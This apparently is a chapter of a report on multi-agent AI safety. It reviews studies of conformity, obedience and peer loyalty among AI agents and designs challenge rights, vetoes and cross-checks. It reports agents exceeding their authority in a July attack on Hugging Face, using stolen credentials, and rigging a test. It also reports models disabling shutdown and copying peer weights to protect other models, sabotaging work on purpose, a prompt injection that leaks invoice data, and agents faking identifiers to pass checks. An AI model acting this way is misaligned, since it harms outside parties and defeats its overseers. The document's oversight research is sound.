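Discussion seems to make agents more willing to accept directly harming one person to save others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the acceptability of harmful acts in moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in pairs or threes. Some dilemmas were personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In personal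 dilemmas, all six models found the harmful act more acceptable in a group, although GPT-4.1 did so only in threes. Pooled across models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study found that this is because they become more sensitive to consequences. Depending on the model, the agent groups instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Agents that give less weight to rules are a concern for oversight because they may break them even when the benefit is small. However, these findings come from ratings of imaginary cases. The agents also reflected only once when alone but talked for six rounds in groups, so longer deliberation may explain part of the shift.

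The way a group argues can lead a decision-maker to accept dangerous advice that it would otherwise have rejected on the same evidence. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, had five agents debate 100 questions for which web sources offered both safe and dangerous advice, while a separate model, the arbiter, read the debate and decided. In neutral debates the arbiter rejected the dangerous advice. With the same evidence, adoption rose steeply, to 100 per cent in the worst case, when three of the five agents argued for the dangerous advice, when one advocate had a title such as "Senior Systems Architect", or when the advocates simply sounded certain. The researchers had instructed some agents to take the unsafe side, so the experiment does not show that agents come to favour dangerous advice on their own.

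### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to help a stranger in trouble if they think others are also there to help. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this in 1968, and psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. A team of agents that divides up a job could behave the same way, because a danger in the finished product may lie outside every agent's part.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how being in a group changes the risks agents accept, using five Claude models. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the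 cost limit. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents.

Programs written by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The agents in teams mostly kept to their own assignments. Developers usually want this, but here it meant that often no agent ran the whole program on real data, and agents that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it.

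A statistical analysis supports this explanation. On average across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, a reduction of 84 per cent. A language model identified these behaviours in the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

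Better evidence comes from changing who was responsible. When the manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it edit any file, the average score rose by 26 points, enough to close the gap. The change worked unevenly on two of the models, however. Responsibility explained less in a second task, a news recommender that could attract more readers by promoting false stories. The gap for Mythos Preview in that task was only 3 points, and missing tests and repairs consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

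The foraging study also found that agents and people took responsibility differently. After a predator caught a pair, people who had made the riskier choice took noticeably more of the blame. Among agents, Okada and colleagues found that the link between making the riskier choice and taking responsibility was weaker after losses than after wins. The amount of responsibility an agent claimed was also a poor predictor of how far it would compromise. An agent that accepts blame may therefore be no more careful the next time.

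### Deference to a coordinator or an employer

Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment is the classic study of obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he recruited 40 men and told them they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer gave a learner, played by an actor, what he believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, while a man who appeared to be in charge told him to continue. Most volunteers went to the highest setting.

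In 2023 researchers gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the volunteer's role in Milgram's obedience experiment, and according to *PAVE* (2026) the models also delivered escalating shocks. This is weak evidence about obedience, because the models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the original experiment. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), which doesn't use Milgram's scenario, reports that agents were more likely to comply with requests they should have refused when the agent asking had a higher status. Some of those requests were mild, such as telling a dirty joke.

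An employer can have the same influence as a coordinator. Employees sometimes break rules to benefit their organisation, for instance by hiding a product's defects from customers. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour and often link it to how strongly employees identify with the organisation.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in 12 models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation covered large purchases and, in its strictest wording, required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across different wordings of the regulation and different fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

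In 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine, compliance fell to zero when a manager had given blanket permission to choose any supplier. A manager cannot waive a state regulation, so the purchases were still unauthorised. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even more reliably, and five models then complied at most 4 per cent of the time. A deadline was the strongest pressure, cutting compliance to 9 per cent or less in all 12 models when the fine was small and the regulation was neutrally worded.

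Mentioning a fine could backfire. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the regulation was a plain command, but in only 34 per cent of trials when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Using the cheaper supplier saved the same amount, so if the chance of an audit were 10 per cent, the expected fine would be only $240. Similarly, late pickups rose when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting children late.

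Examples set by other agents had an uneven effect. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent after it read that a peer's company had been fined, but news that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models. The peers existed only in the prompt, and each trial involved one working agent, so the experiment measures how agents respond to an employer and to news of others, not how they interact. The assistant also had instructions to keep costs down, so its violations may reflect obedience to whoever was asking rather than attachment to the company.

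### Loyalty to peers

Conformity also depends on who is in the majority. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues used as a model, people accepted a wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when it came from their own group, 8 per cent when it came from another group, and 32 per cent when there were no groups.

Language models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The rate at which they followed a wrong majority rose from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent when the majority came from their own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when it came from outsiders. Even meaningless labels had an effect. A model in "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2 per cent of the time. Models did not discount people in this way, perhaps because their training encourages them to defer to people.

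When one outsider correctly contradicted a model's own group, conformity to the group's wrong answer rose to 21.4 per cent. This could be a problem for a company that uses another developer's model to correct its agents. However, most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as the agents in the July attack did, so group labels alone are unlikely to explain what those agents did for one another.

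Loyalty to other agents can also lead agents to act against the people in charge. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions to protect another model. Some deliberately made errors in their work, while others disabled a shutdown process or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to safety. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

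The cause is unknown. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that models might be imitating human concern for others or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The second explanation would be better for oversight, since an agent averse to causing harm might also hesitate to attack an outside company, though the July attack gives little reason to expect such hesitation.

### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope

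In a report published by METR, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort 100 attackers by main motive. All 100 had joined in the busiest hour of recruitment. The report also has a count that allows several motives per attacker. It lists 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials. Another agent had directly assigned 25 of them, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

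Many attackers had no clear idea how the intrusion would help them. JAN183411, which later coordinated much of it, hoped other agents' logs would contain something new, and noted that it had a large budget and could help others. The investigators did not notice any agents free-riding, that is, relying on the others' work while concentrating on their own tasks.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their authority. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. The investigators found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment, and ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent that recognised the attack as out of scope reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It was influenced both by its peers and by having no permitted way to complete its task. KAM1196A, the agent that had promised to risk its own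 target, deferred to the group more explicitly, writing, "We should obey collective."

At least one agent declined to get involved when it came across a Hugging Face account that another agent had probably taken over and used to upload malicious datasets, because it concluded that the activity was malicious. Another agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it to do either, but it continued to use stolen credentials.

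The agent that declined had judged another agent's actions, whereas most of those that joined were considering their own next step in work already under way. Judging another agent may have made the attack easier to recognise, though a single case cannot establish this. The agent's refusal did not stop the others, because no agent that noticed the wrongdoing alerted a person.

### How far the written reasoning shows the cause

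The models in Hu and Qu's experiment rarely mentioned the repeated answer when explaining why they had changed their answers. The researchers knew the repeated answer was the cause only because they had changed nothing else.

In Okamoto and colleagues' study, the agent's reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of violations, so a reviewer could usually tell which rule the agent had broken. These mentions do not show why the agent broke it. Two of the four most compliant models also had the highest rates of violations that never mentioned the regulation, at about 7 per cent each.

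The labels from the July attack include helping peers but have no category for doing something because others are doing it, so the 21 per cent figure cannot measure conformity. All 100 agents had joined the attack, so there is no comparison with agents that stayed out. If those agents were equally curious about the scorer, curiosity would not explain who attacked. Written reasoning is still useful for seeing that an agent knew its action was not allowed. Finding out why it went ahead would require running similar agents with and without the group's messages.

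### Changed preferences and sheer numbers

A group can take more risks even if none of these pressures affects its members. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one form of this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides separately whether it is wise. The step happens if even one of them goes ahead, and that person is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

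As with the group's repeated experiments, if n agents decide independently, each with the same chance p of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5 per cent and n is 700, that chance is about 97 per cent, even though a single agent would act on average only once in 200 opportunities.

The formula also shows that influence raises the chance that someone acts by a larger proportion in a small group than in a large one. Suppose that being in a group doubles each agent's chance of acting, from 0.5 to 1 per cent. In a group of ten, the chance that someone acts almost doubles, from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent. In a group of 700, it rises only from 97 to 99.9 per cent, because someone was almost certain to act anyway. In a large group, influence mainly affects how many others follow.

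Copies of one model are unlikely to act independently, because whatever tempts one will probably tempt the rest. Suppose the temptation arises in only one situation in ten, and each agent then has a 5 per cent chance of acting. Each agent's average chance of acting is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that any of the 700 acts in a given situation falls from 97 to about 10 per cent. When the temptation does arise, however, about 35 agents act at once, compared with three or four if they were independent. A group of copies may therefore behave well for a long time and then fail on a larger scale than the simple formula predicts.

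About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the July attack. If each had had a 0.5 per cent chance of joining, only about six would have taken part, so the size of the group alone cannot explain the attack unless each agent was already quite likely to join. Something made joining much more likely. It may have been social pressure, but most of the agents also ran on the same model, many had similar unsolved tasks, and the board had given them working tools. These causes are hard to separate without a comparison group that never saw the board.

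Cautious members may also have less effect on a group than one would expect from their number. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks that tempted them to act unethically. When some members of a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. The difference was still 2.27 points after excluding cases in which an agent or team refused the job, so teams refusing less often explains only about a fifth of the original difference.

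Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in a position to act alone should give more weight to the judgement of others in the same position. For agents, doing so helps only if the others are cautious. On 11 July, an agent that followed the majority of agents with several hours on the board would have joined the attack.

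## Challenge rights and vetoes

On 11 July, a cautious agent on the message board could join the attack or stay out of it, but neither choice stopped the others. A challenge right would have let it trigger a delay, a review or a halt without persuading the majority. Without such a right, a group can easily work around its objectors, as the consulting teams did in the study by Shen and colleagues.

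### The choices in a challenge right

Suppose a maintenance agent proposes to delete 40,000 old customer records, and the company lets other agents object. The company should probably give this right to a few agents that can see the records but have no stake in the task. Agents working on the same clean-up have an interest in finishing it, and if every agent in the company could object, some that know nothing about the records would raise false alarms.

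The company also has to decide which grounds for objection count. Agents that may object only to technical faults will let a flawless deletion through even if nobody permitted it. One remedy is to require every proposal to include the name of the principal who permitted the action and the place where that permission is written down. An agent can then object to a blank entry without making a moral judgement.

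If an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, it has to wait until someone settles any objection to it. Otherwise the objection can't prevent the action. A draft report can go ahead while an objection is pending, because its author can withdraw it later.

The length of the challenge window matters most when silence counts as consent, because someone then has to read the proposal and object before time runs out. If silence counts as refusal, a short window is safe, but work stops whenever nobody is available to approve it.

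Someone must also rule on the objection. If the maintenance agent can dismiss it, the objection is only advice. If the objector makes the final decision, one faulty agent can block everything the company does. Having a third party decide avoids both problems but takes time.

People who object also need protection from blame. An agent that objects has no career to lose, but the other agents can exclude it from the work. Training can also remove the habit of objecting if developers reward only finished tasks, because halting a task then lowers the agent's reward. To protect objections, developers therefore have to reward well-founded ones.

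Speaking on an objector's behalf may not be enough to make them feel safe. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, some of which used a language model to pass on the minority's views. In those groups, people in the minority took part more, but their psychological safety (the sense that nobody will punish them for speaking up) fell.

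### The two-challenge rule and the stop cord

Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who sees a colleague making a dangerous error must say so, and repeat the challenge if nothing changes. If the second challenge also gets no adequate response, the pilot assumes the colleague is incapacitated and takes the controls.

The rule addresses a real problem. In a simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), captains pretended to become incapacitated while approaching the runway in poor weather. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors and found failures to monitor or challenge in 31 of them. Airlines introduced the rule along with much broader training in teamwork, so accident statistics cannot show how many crashes the rule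 itself has prevented.

Hospitals adapted the rule, usually with a milder last step. After two challenges without a proper answer, a nurse or junior doctor goes to someone more senior. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) found that trainee anaesthetists challenged their superiors more effectively in a simulated operation after learning the rule. But *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reported a randomised trial with practising anaesthetists in which a workshop on speaking up made no measurable difference, so telling people that they may object is evidently not always enough.

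Workers need less courage to use Toyota's stop cord. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the production line, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. The line stops only if the leader hasn't dealt with the fault by the time the car reaches a fixed point. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so a worker can pull the cord without being certain.

The best-known evidence comes from a car factory in Fremont, California, which General Motors closed in 1982 and reopened with Toyota two years later. Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) describes how quality and productivity rose to among the best in General Motors with largely the same workers. The new managers had also changed the training, job design and their treatment of workers, so the cord that let workers stop the line can account for only part of the improvement.

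In both human models, the action stops unless somebody deals with the objection. A pilot who does not answer loses the controls, and the line stops if the team leader does not come. The agents in July mostly adopted the opposite rule, under which an action went ahead unless somebody objected in time.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP in July 2026

The agents on the message board invented their own challenge rights, using words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and GO. No principal had given them any. OpenAI describes the board's protocol as helping to "resolve conflicting actions among agents", and agents mostly used these messages for that purpose.

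Wijk and colleagues describe one case in which the rules worked well, judged by the group's own aims. A team of agents had built a replacement for one of the test's target programs and stored it in a shared cache, hoping that a reset would load it in place of the real target. Agent B owned the stored copy, and only B was supposed to write to it. The copy later disappeared, and B did not answer.

Another team member, D, tested its own copy but hesitated to upload it. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D wrote in its reasoning. It recalled that a third agent had once waited before making an emergency upload, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the backup. When B returned, it thanked D and promised not to write to the cache itself.

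D had considered ownership, precedent and the risk of waiting, and had given its teammates time to object, which would be good practice in other settings. But the file was part of a plan to deceive the test, and the procedure did not require D to ask whether OpenAI had permitted it.

Other agents used the rules more carelessly. One posted a higher-stakes proposal, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds, and did so when no one answered. Another agent found that someone had overwritten a shared repository despite its HOLD, which meant an upcoming job would run the wrong code. It planned to restore the right version and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold but decided to follow it anyway.

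An agent could also treat the absence of a HOLD as permission. One agent gained access to credentials for a cloud computing service. It noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The credentials belonged to someone else, so the board's permission did not authorize the agent to use them. In another case, an agent gave a GO for an experiment on condition that the agent carrying it out accepted "permadeath", the permanent loss of its own run.

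The signed messages of 13 July were part of the same system. The agent CDA23, an important coordinator that day, announced that future GO messages would need a signature. Wijk and colleagues believe CDA23 designed the scheme largely so that agents could prove who they were when they gave a HOLD, GO or VETO. Like the HOLDs and countdowns, the scheme did not test whether anyone had authorised the work.

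There was at least one exception. An agent found email credentials on a machine the group had broken into, and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first one obeyed: "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

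That veto stopped an unauthorised act and protected someone outside the group, so the board's rules did more than protect its project. But the agent that issued it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later started the intrusion, a larger unauthorised act that the veto did not prevent. The agent also seems to have advised getting the data directly from Hugging Face instead.

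### How much silence is worth

If an observer glances at the board every ten minutes, they have a 40 in 600, or 1 in 15, chance of catching a 40-second window. An observer who catches it has on average only 20 seconds left to read the proposal and reply.

Silence from such an observer is therefore very weak evidence of consent. Suppose the observer has a 50 per cent chance of being one that would object if it saw the proposal. An observer that would object stays silent 14 times in 15, and one that would not object always stays silent. After hearing nothing, the proposer should lower its estimate that the observer would object from 50 per cent to only 48 per cent (14/29).

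Adding observers raises the chance that at least one sees the proposal before the window closes. If they look at independent times, the chance is about 50 per cent with ten observers and about 97 per cent with 50. However, seeing the proposal doesn't help if 20 seconds is too short to judge it, or if every observer assumes that someone else will judge it. For a single observer to be sure of seeing the proposal and having time to answer, the window has to last ten minutes plus the time it takes to answer.

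A longer challenge window does not help if nobody is watching. For actions that could do serious harm, it is safer to require a reply from a named challenger and to treat silence as a refusal. The proposer then has a reason to choose a challenger that is available and to give it enough time.

### One veto, a quorum or a person

The simplest strong challenge right lets any agent stop any action. In a large group, this blocks far too many sound actions. If each of 50 agents independently vetoes 2 per cent of sound actions by mistake, only about 36 per cent of sound actions go ahead (0.98 to the power of 50).

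A quorum, which stops an action only after several objections, reduces the waste but also lets more bad actions through. Suppose the same agents are reluctant to object, so that each independently vetoes only 5 per cent of bad actions. The table compares three vetoing rules with a rule under which one objection pauses the action and a person decides. Suppose also that the person is right nine times in ten, whether the action is sound or bad.

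| Rule for 50 agents | Sound actions that go ahead | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One veto stops the action | 36% | 92% |
| Two vetoes stop it | 74% | 72% |
| Three vetoes stop it | 92% | 46% |
| One objection pauses it and a person decides | 94% | 83% |

On these assumptions, referral to a person does better than a quorum of two or three on both measures, but it takes a lot of the person's time. If the group proposes 100 sound actions a day, about 64 will reach the person. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than five hours. Reid and colleagues include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures they expect from multi-agent systems.

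A few good challengers would improve the balance. Suppose five agents may object instead of 50, and each still vetoes 2 per cent of sound actions but catches half of the bad ones. If one veto is enough to block an action, 90 per cent of sound actions go ahead and 97 per cent of bad ones are stopped. A person who reviewed every objection would see only about ten sound actions a day. It is hard to find challengers that catch half of the bad actions without raising more false alarms, because an agent that objects more readily will usually object to more good proposals too.

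All these figures assume that agents err independently, which is unlikely if they read the same messages. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) asked six open-weight models to judge whether content was unsafe, then to judge it again after reading a message from six invented peers. The models also formed a panel, which flagged an item when at least four of them did.

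When the models judged alone, the average member wrongly flagged 36.4 per cent of harmless items and the panel 21.6 per cent, so combining the verdicts helped. When the invented peers all called the items unsafe, the average member wrongly flagged 87.5 per cent and the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless items, including a question about the best way to gut a fish. Some of the rise came from asking the models a second time with peers present, since the panel flagged 43 per cent of harmless items even when the peers abstained.

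The models followed a push towards "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time, but a push towards "safe" only 17 per cent. One mistaken alarm on a shared board could therefore produce enough vetoes to meet any quorum, and an agent could deliberately raise a false alarm to obstruct others' work. As a precaution, challengers could record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. The models in the panel were small and fairly old, and the commercial models that Hu and Qu tried varied widely, so a company would have to measure this effect in its own agents. A false-veto rate of 2 per cent may also be optimistic.

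### Whether dissent survives discussion

A weaker kind of challenge right lets an agent object to an action but not block it. Its value depends on whether the objection changes anyone's mind. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win over a group that starts out wrong.

In the model, each agent has a private answer and states a public one. When the majority disagrees with an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer instead with probability c. An agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. An agent that states its private answer may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so the more disagreement it sees. The net rate of correction is γ = ρ(2r − 1), where ρ measures how readily agents reconsider and r is the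 probability that they then reach the right answer.

When almost everyone is wrong, the number of agents that privately hold the right answer changes in each round by a factor of 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The minority grows if the gains from open dissent, (1 − c)γ, exceed the losses from agents that go along with the majority and come to agree with it, ca. This gives a critical rate of withholding:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

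Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8. Then γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. If agents hide 40 per cent of their dissent, the correct minority at first grows by 16 per cent a round. If they hide 70 per cent, the minority shrinks by 17 per cent a round and the group stays wrong.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on teams drawn from nine language models. Each agent held some private clues, and only the combined clues revealed the right answer. As the model predicts, the further a team's withholding rate rose above the critical value, the less the team gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect.

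Encouraging dissent has limits, however. In a further test on four models, the researchers controlled how often agents hid their dissent. Forcing agents always to hide it removed nearly all of the gain from discussion, but forcing them never to hide it helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

Models that reason before answering often voiced dissent, but they also readily adopted the majority's answer and tended to share only evidence that supported their own view. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful, but developers would seldom want to do that for agents with difficult work. More capable agents may therefore need something stronger than a right to speak.

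The formula suggests another reason for a right to block. It assumes that reconsidering usually leads agents to the right answer, which is plausible for a puzzle. If agents tempted by a forbidden shortcut usually decide to take it when they reconsider, r is below one half and γ is negative. With ρ at 1 and r at 0.4, a minority that opposes the shortcut shrinks by a fifth each round even if nobody hides dissent. In July, agents that recognised the attack as out of scope often found ways to justify it anyway. An objection that put the action on hold would still have worked.

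An agent that gives in may also keep some trace of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four models answering questions that depend on an intermediate fact. Agents that yielded to a scripted majority still represented the fact behind their own answer while stating a different answer. When a coordinator instead ordered every agent to state the other answer, the reading for the original fact fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in one model, and from between 0.48 and 0.79 to 0.04 or less in the other three. These results are a reason to ask challengers for their views before a coordinator gives an order, though they do not show that the agents still believed their first answers.

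### Assigned dissenters and harmful choices

An organisation can also appoint an agent to argue against whatever the group prefers. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for such a devil's advocate in groups of people choosing between job applicants. The model has to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for choosing the rival, in no more than 75 words and without inventing facts. The study favours this kind of message when a group has agreed quickly and without opposition.

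People assigned to be devil's advocates often do it badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which they struggled to argue for things they did not believe and made superficial arguments. A language model may be better at it, but an advocate that must oppose every plan will object to good and bad ones alike. Only its reasons, not the fact that it objects, can be evidence against a plan, and someone has to weigh them. An assigned devil's advocate should therefore not have a binding veto.

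There is much less evidence on whether dissenters reduce harmful choices than on whether they improve answers to puzzles. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) instructed two agents in each group of ten to act as individuals. In English, these groups scored exactly at the average on the study's index of collective pathology, so the dissenters made them neither better nor worse. The two agents adopted the group's language of harmony, and elsewhere in the study they scored about 13 times worse than the agents around them. The same kind of instruction produced resistance at one point, when the coordinator enforced silence, but the resistance did not last.

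Letting an agent withdraw from a task seems to work better. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that telling agents they could quit made them substantially safer and only slightly reduced the work they completed. These agents worked alone, however. In a group, the others may continue the task after one agent quits.

Blocking actions can be far more disruptive. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) added a safety check to agents handling airline and retail customers. The check stopped up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks safely. Much of the problem was that agents invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. The two models were small, and larger ones might recover better. Still, an agent whose action is vetoed needs a permitted way to continue, or permission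 to stop, because otherwise it may look for a way round the veto. Many of the July agents had impossible tasks and large budgets, so a veto that offered neither would probably have led some of them to do this.

### Whether a similar agent would object

A serious objection is that a challenger with the same training as its peers will share their blind spots. Nearly all the agents with several hours on the board joined the July attack, so naming one of them challenger might have achieved nothing.

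The email veto suggests that this is too pessimistic. It came from an agent deeply involved in the hacking, or at least one very like it, after another agent asked directly about a single act. The agent that refused to join the attack was also judging someone else's behaviour. Similar agents can evidently object when they have to judge a specific proposal, even if they seldom do so unprompted. Two cases among so many agents are too few to show how often this would happen, and a challenger that shares the group's goal will still tend to overlook a breach that serves it.

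When Hu and Qu's models were asked only whether something was unsafe, they said yes far too often. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams did much better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, even though it ran on the same model as the others. A challenger should therefore have a separate task, no share in the group's success and a narrow question to answer, such as who permitted the action. It should also see the proposal without the group's arguments for it.

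Using another developer's model could remove some of the shared blind spots, but disagreement between models does not necessarily indicate better judgement. Soffer and colleagues point out that their models resisted a wrong majority of outsiders without checking any facts. A challenger that discounts a group merely for being outsiders may reject its good proposals as readily as its bad ones.

For some limits, the best challenger is a simple program rather than an agent. It can refuse any payment above a cap or any connection to a server not on an approved list, and no argument from other agents will change the result. The program still needs sound engineering, since the July agents got out through a flaw in the software meant to contain them. It also can enforce only the limits that someone thought to write down.

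## Cross-checks by other agents and by people

A cross-check sends every action of a certain kind to a reviewer that did not propose it, so unlike a challenge right, it doesn't depend on an agent deciding to object. Companies have long used separation of duties in the same way, so that the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. The reviewer may be another agent, an ordinary program or a person. How much a second reviewer adds depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

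### From request to action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. During the task, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw data the user wanted to withhold.

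A reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it. The reviewer also needs the user's original restriction and the file's history to find the problem. That history should come from a log of the agent's commands, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may not mention it when describing its work.

To catch an unsanctioned risk, the reviewer also has to ask who authorised this action, on this data and for this purpose. A reviewer who checks only whether the attachment opens and the sums add up will pass the file. The agents in the July attack checked one another's work in a similar way. On 11 July, a second agent reproduced the method for extracting data from Hugging Face before others built on it. This was a good test of whether the method worked, but it didn't check whether anyone had permitted its use.

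*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examines reviewers that can overrule the agent that made the original decision. Such a reviewer can correct a bad decision or spoil a good one. When given an explicit menu of actions, only one of two models stopped spoiling good decisions, and it then also declined to step in where it would have helped. It is usually safer to let a reviewer refuse an action but not substitute another, because a mistaken refusal causes a delay but doesn't replace a good action with a worse one.

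As with a challenge, an irreversible action has to wait for the verdict. A later check can still justify withdrawing the agent's access, but the auditor will already have the file. The action that is carried out must also be the one that was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) lists security flaws, since fixed, in agent tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. In some, the tool showed one command for approval but ran a different program, or ran the approved command in another folder. Checking the authorisation again when an action takes effect would prevent such mismatches.

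Agents seem to respect a clear refusal in ordinary work. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), which included tasks such as changing addresses and exchanging goods, none of 300 denied actions took effect, while agents completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In some of the unfinished cases, agents asked again for permission they already had. However, an agent with an impossible task has much more reason to look for a way around a refusal.

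### One step, one task, many agents

The simplest cross-check compares a single proposed step with what the agent is allowed to do. If it had covered all of the July agents' traffic, this check would have blocked their commands to Hugging Face's servers, because each agent was allowed to attack only its own practice target. It would not have stopped the invoice file, because nothing in that step was forbidden.

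Catching the invoice file requires checking the whole task against its authorisation. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which files derive from which. Before an important action, the monitor predicts the action's likely effect and compares it with the user's restriction. It can allow the action, report a violation or return "unknown" if the record has gaps.

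Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations. It reported 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 95 per cent of the violations that were visible in the step itself and 86 per cent of those that depended on earlier steps. Detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 20 per cent when the monitor had no memory of earlier events. It fell to 37.5 per cent, and false alarms tripled, when the monitor did not have the user's restriction, so a general warning about sensitive data works much less well than knowing what the user forbade.

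Even a check of the whole task can miss the combined effect of several agents. When the phone company's three agents each offered the same customer a $45 credit, each credit was within that agent's limit. A reviewer would have had grounds to refuse the third only if it could see all the credits and knew about the $100 annual cap.

The reviewer also has to reserve the money for one agent before it answers another. Suppose the customer already has one credit of $45, and the other two agents request approval for $45 each at the same moment. If the reviewer checks each request separately, it calculates a new total of $90 both times and approves both, which brings the actual total to $135.

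The agents must also all report to the same reviewer, and complete records are hard to get across an organisation. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of their monitor's data, the monitor detected only 64 per cent of violations that depended on earlier steps. Agents also finished only 77 per cent of harmless runs, because the system blocked any action with an "unknown" verdict. These tests followed one agent at a time. Tracking files between many agents, some of which share logins, would probably leave more gaps.

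### Why independence matters more than numbers

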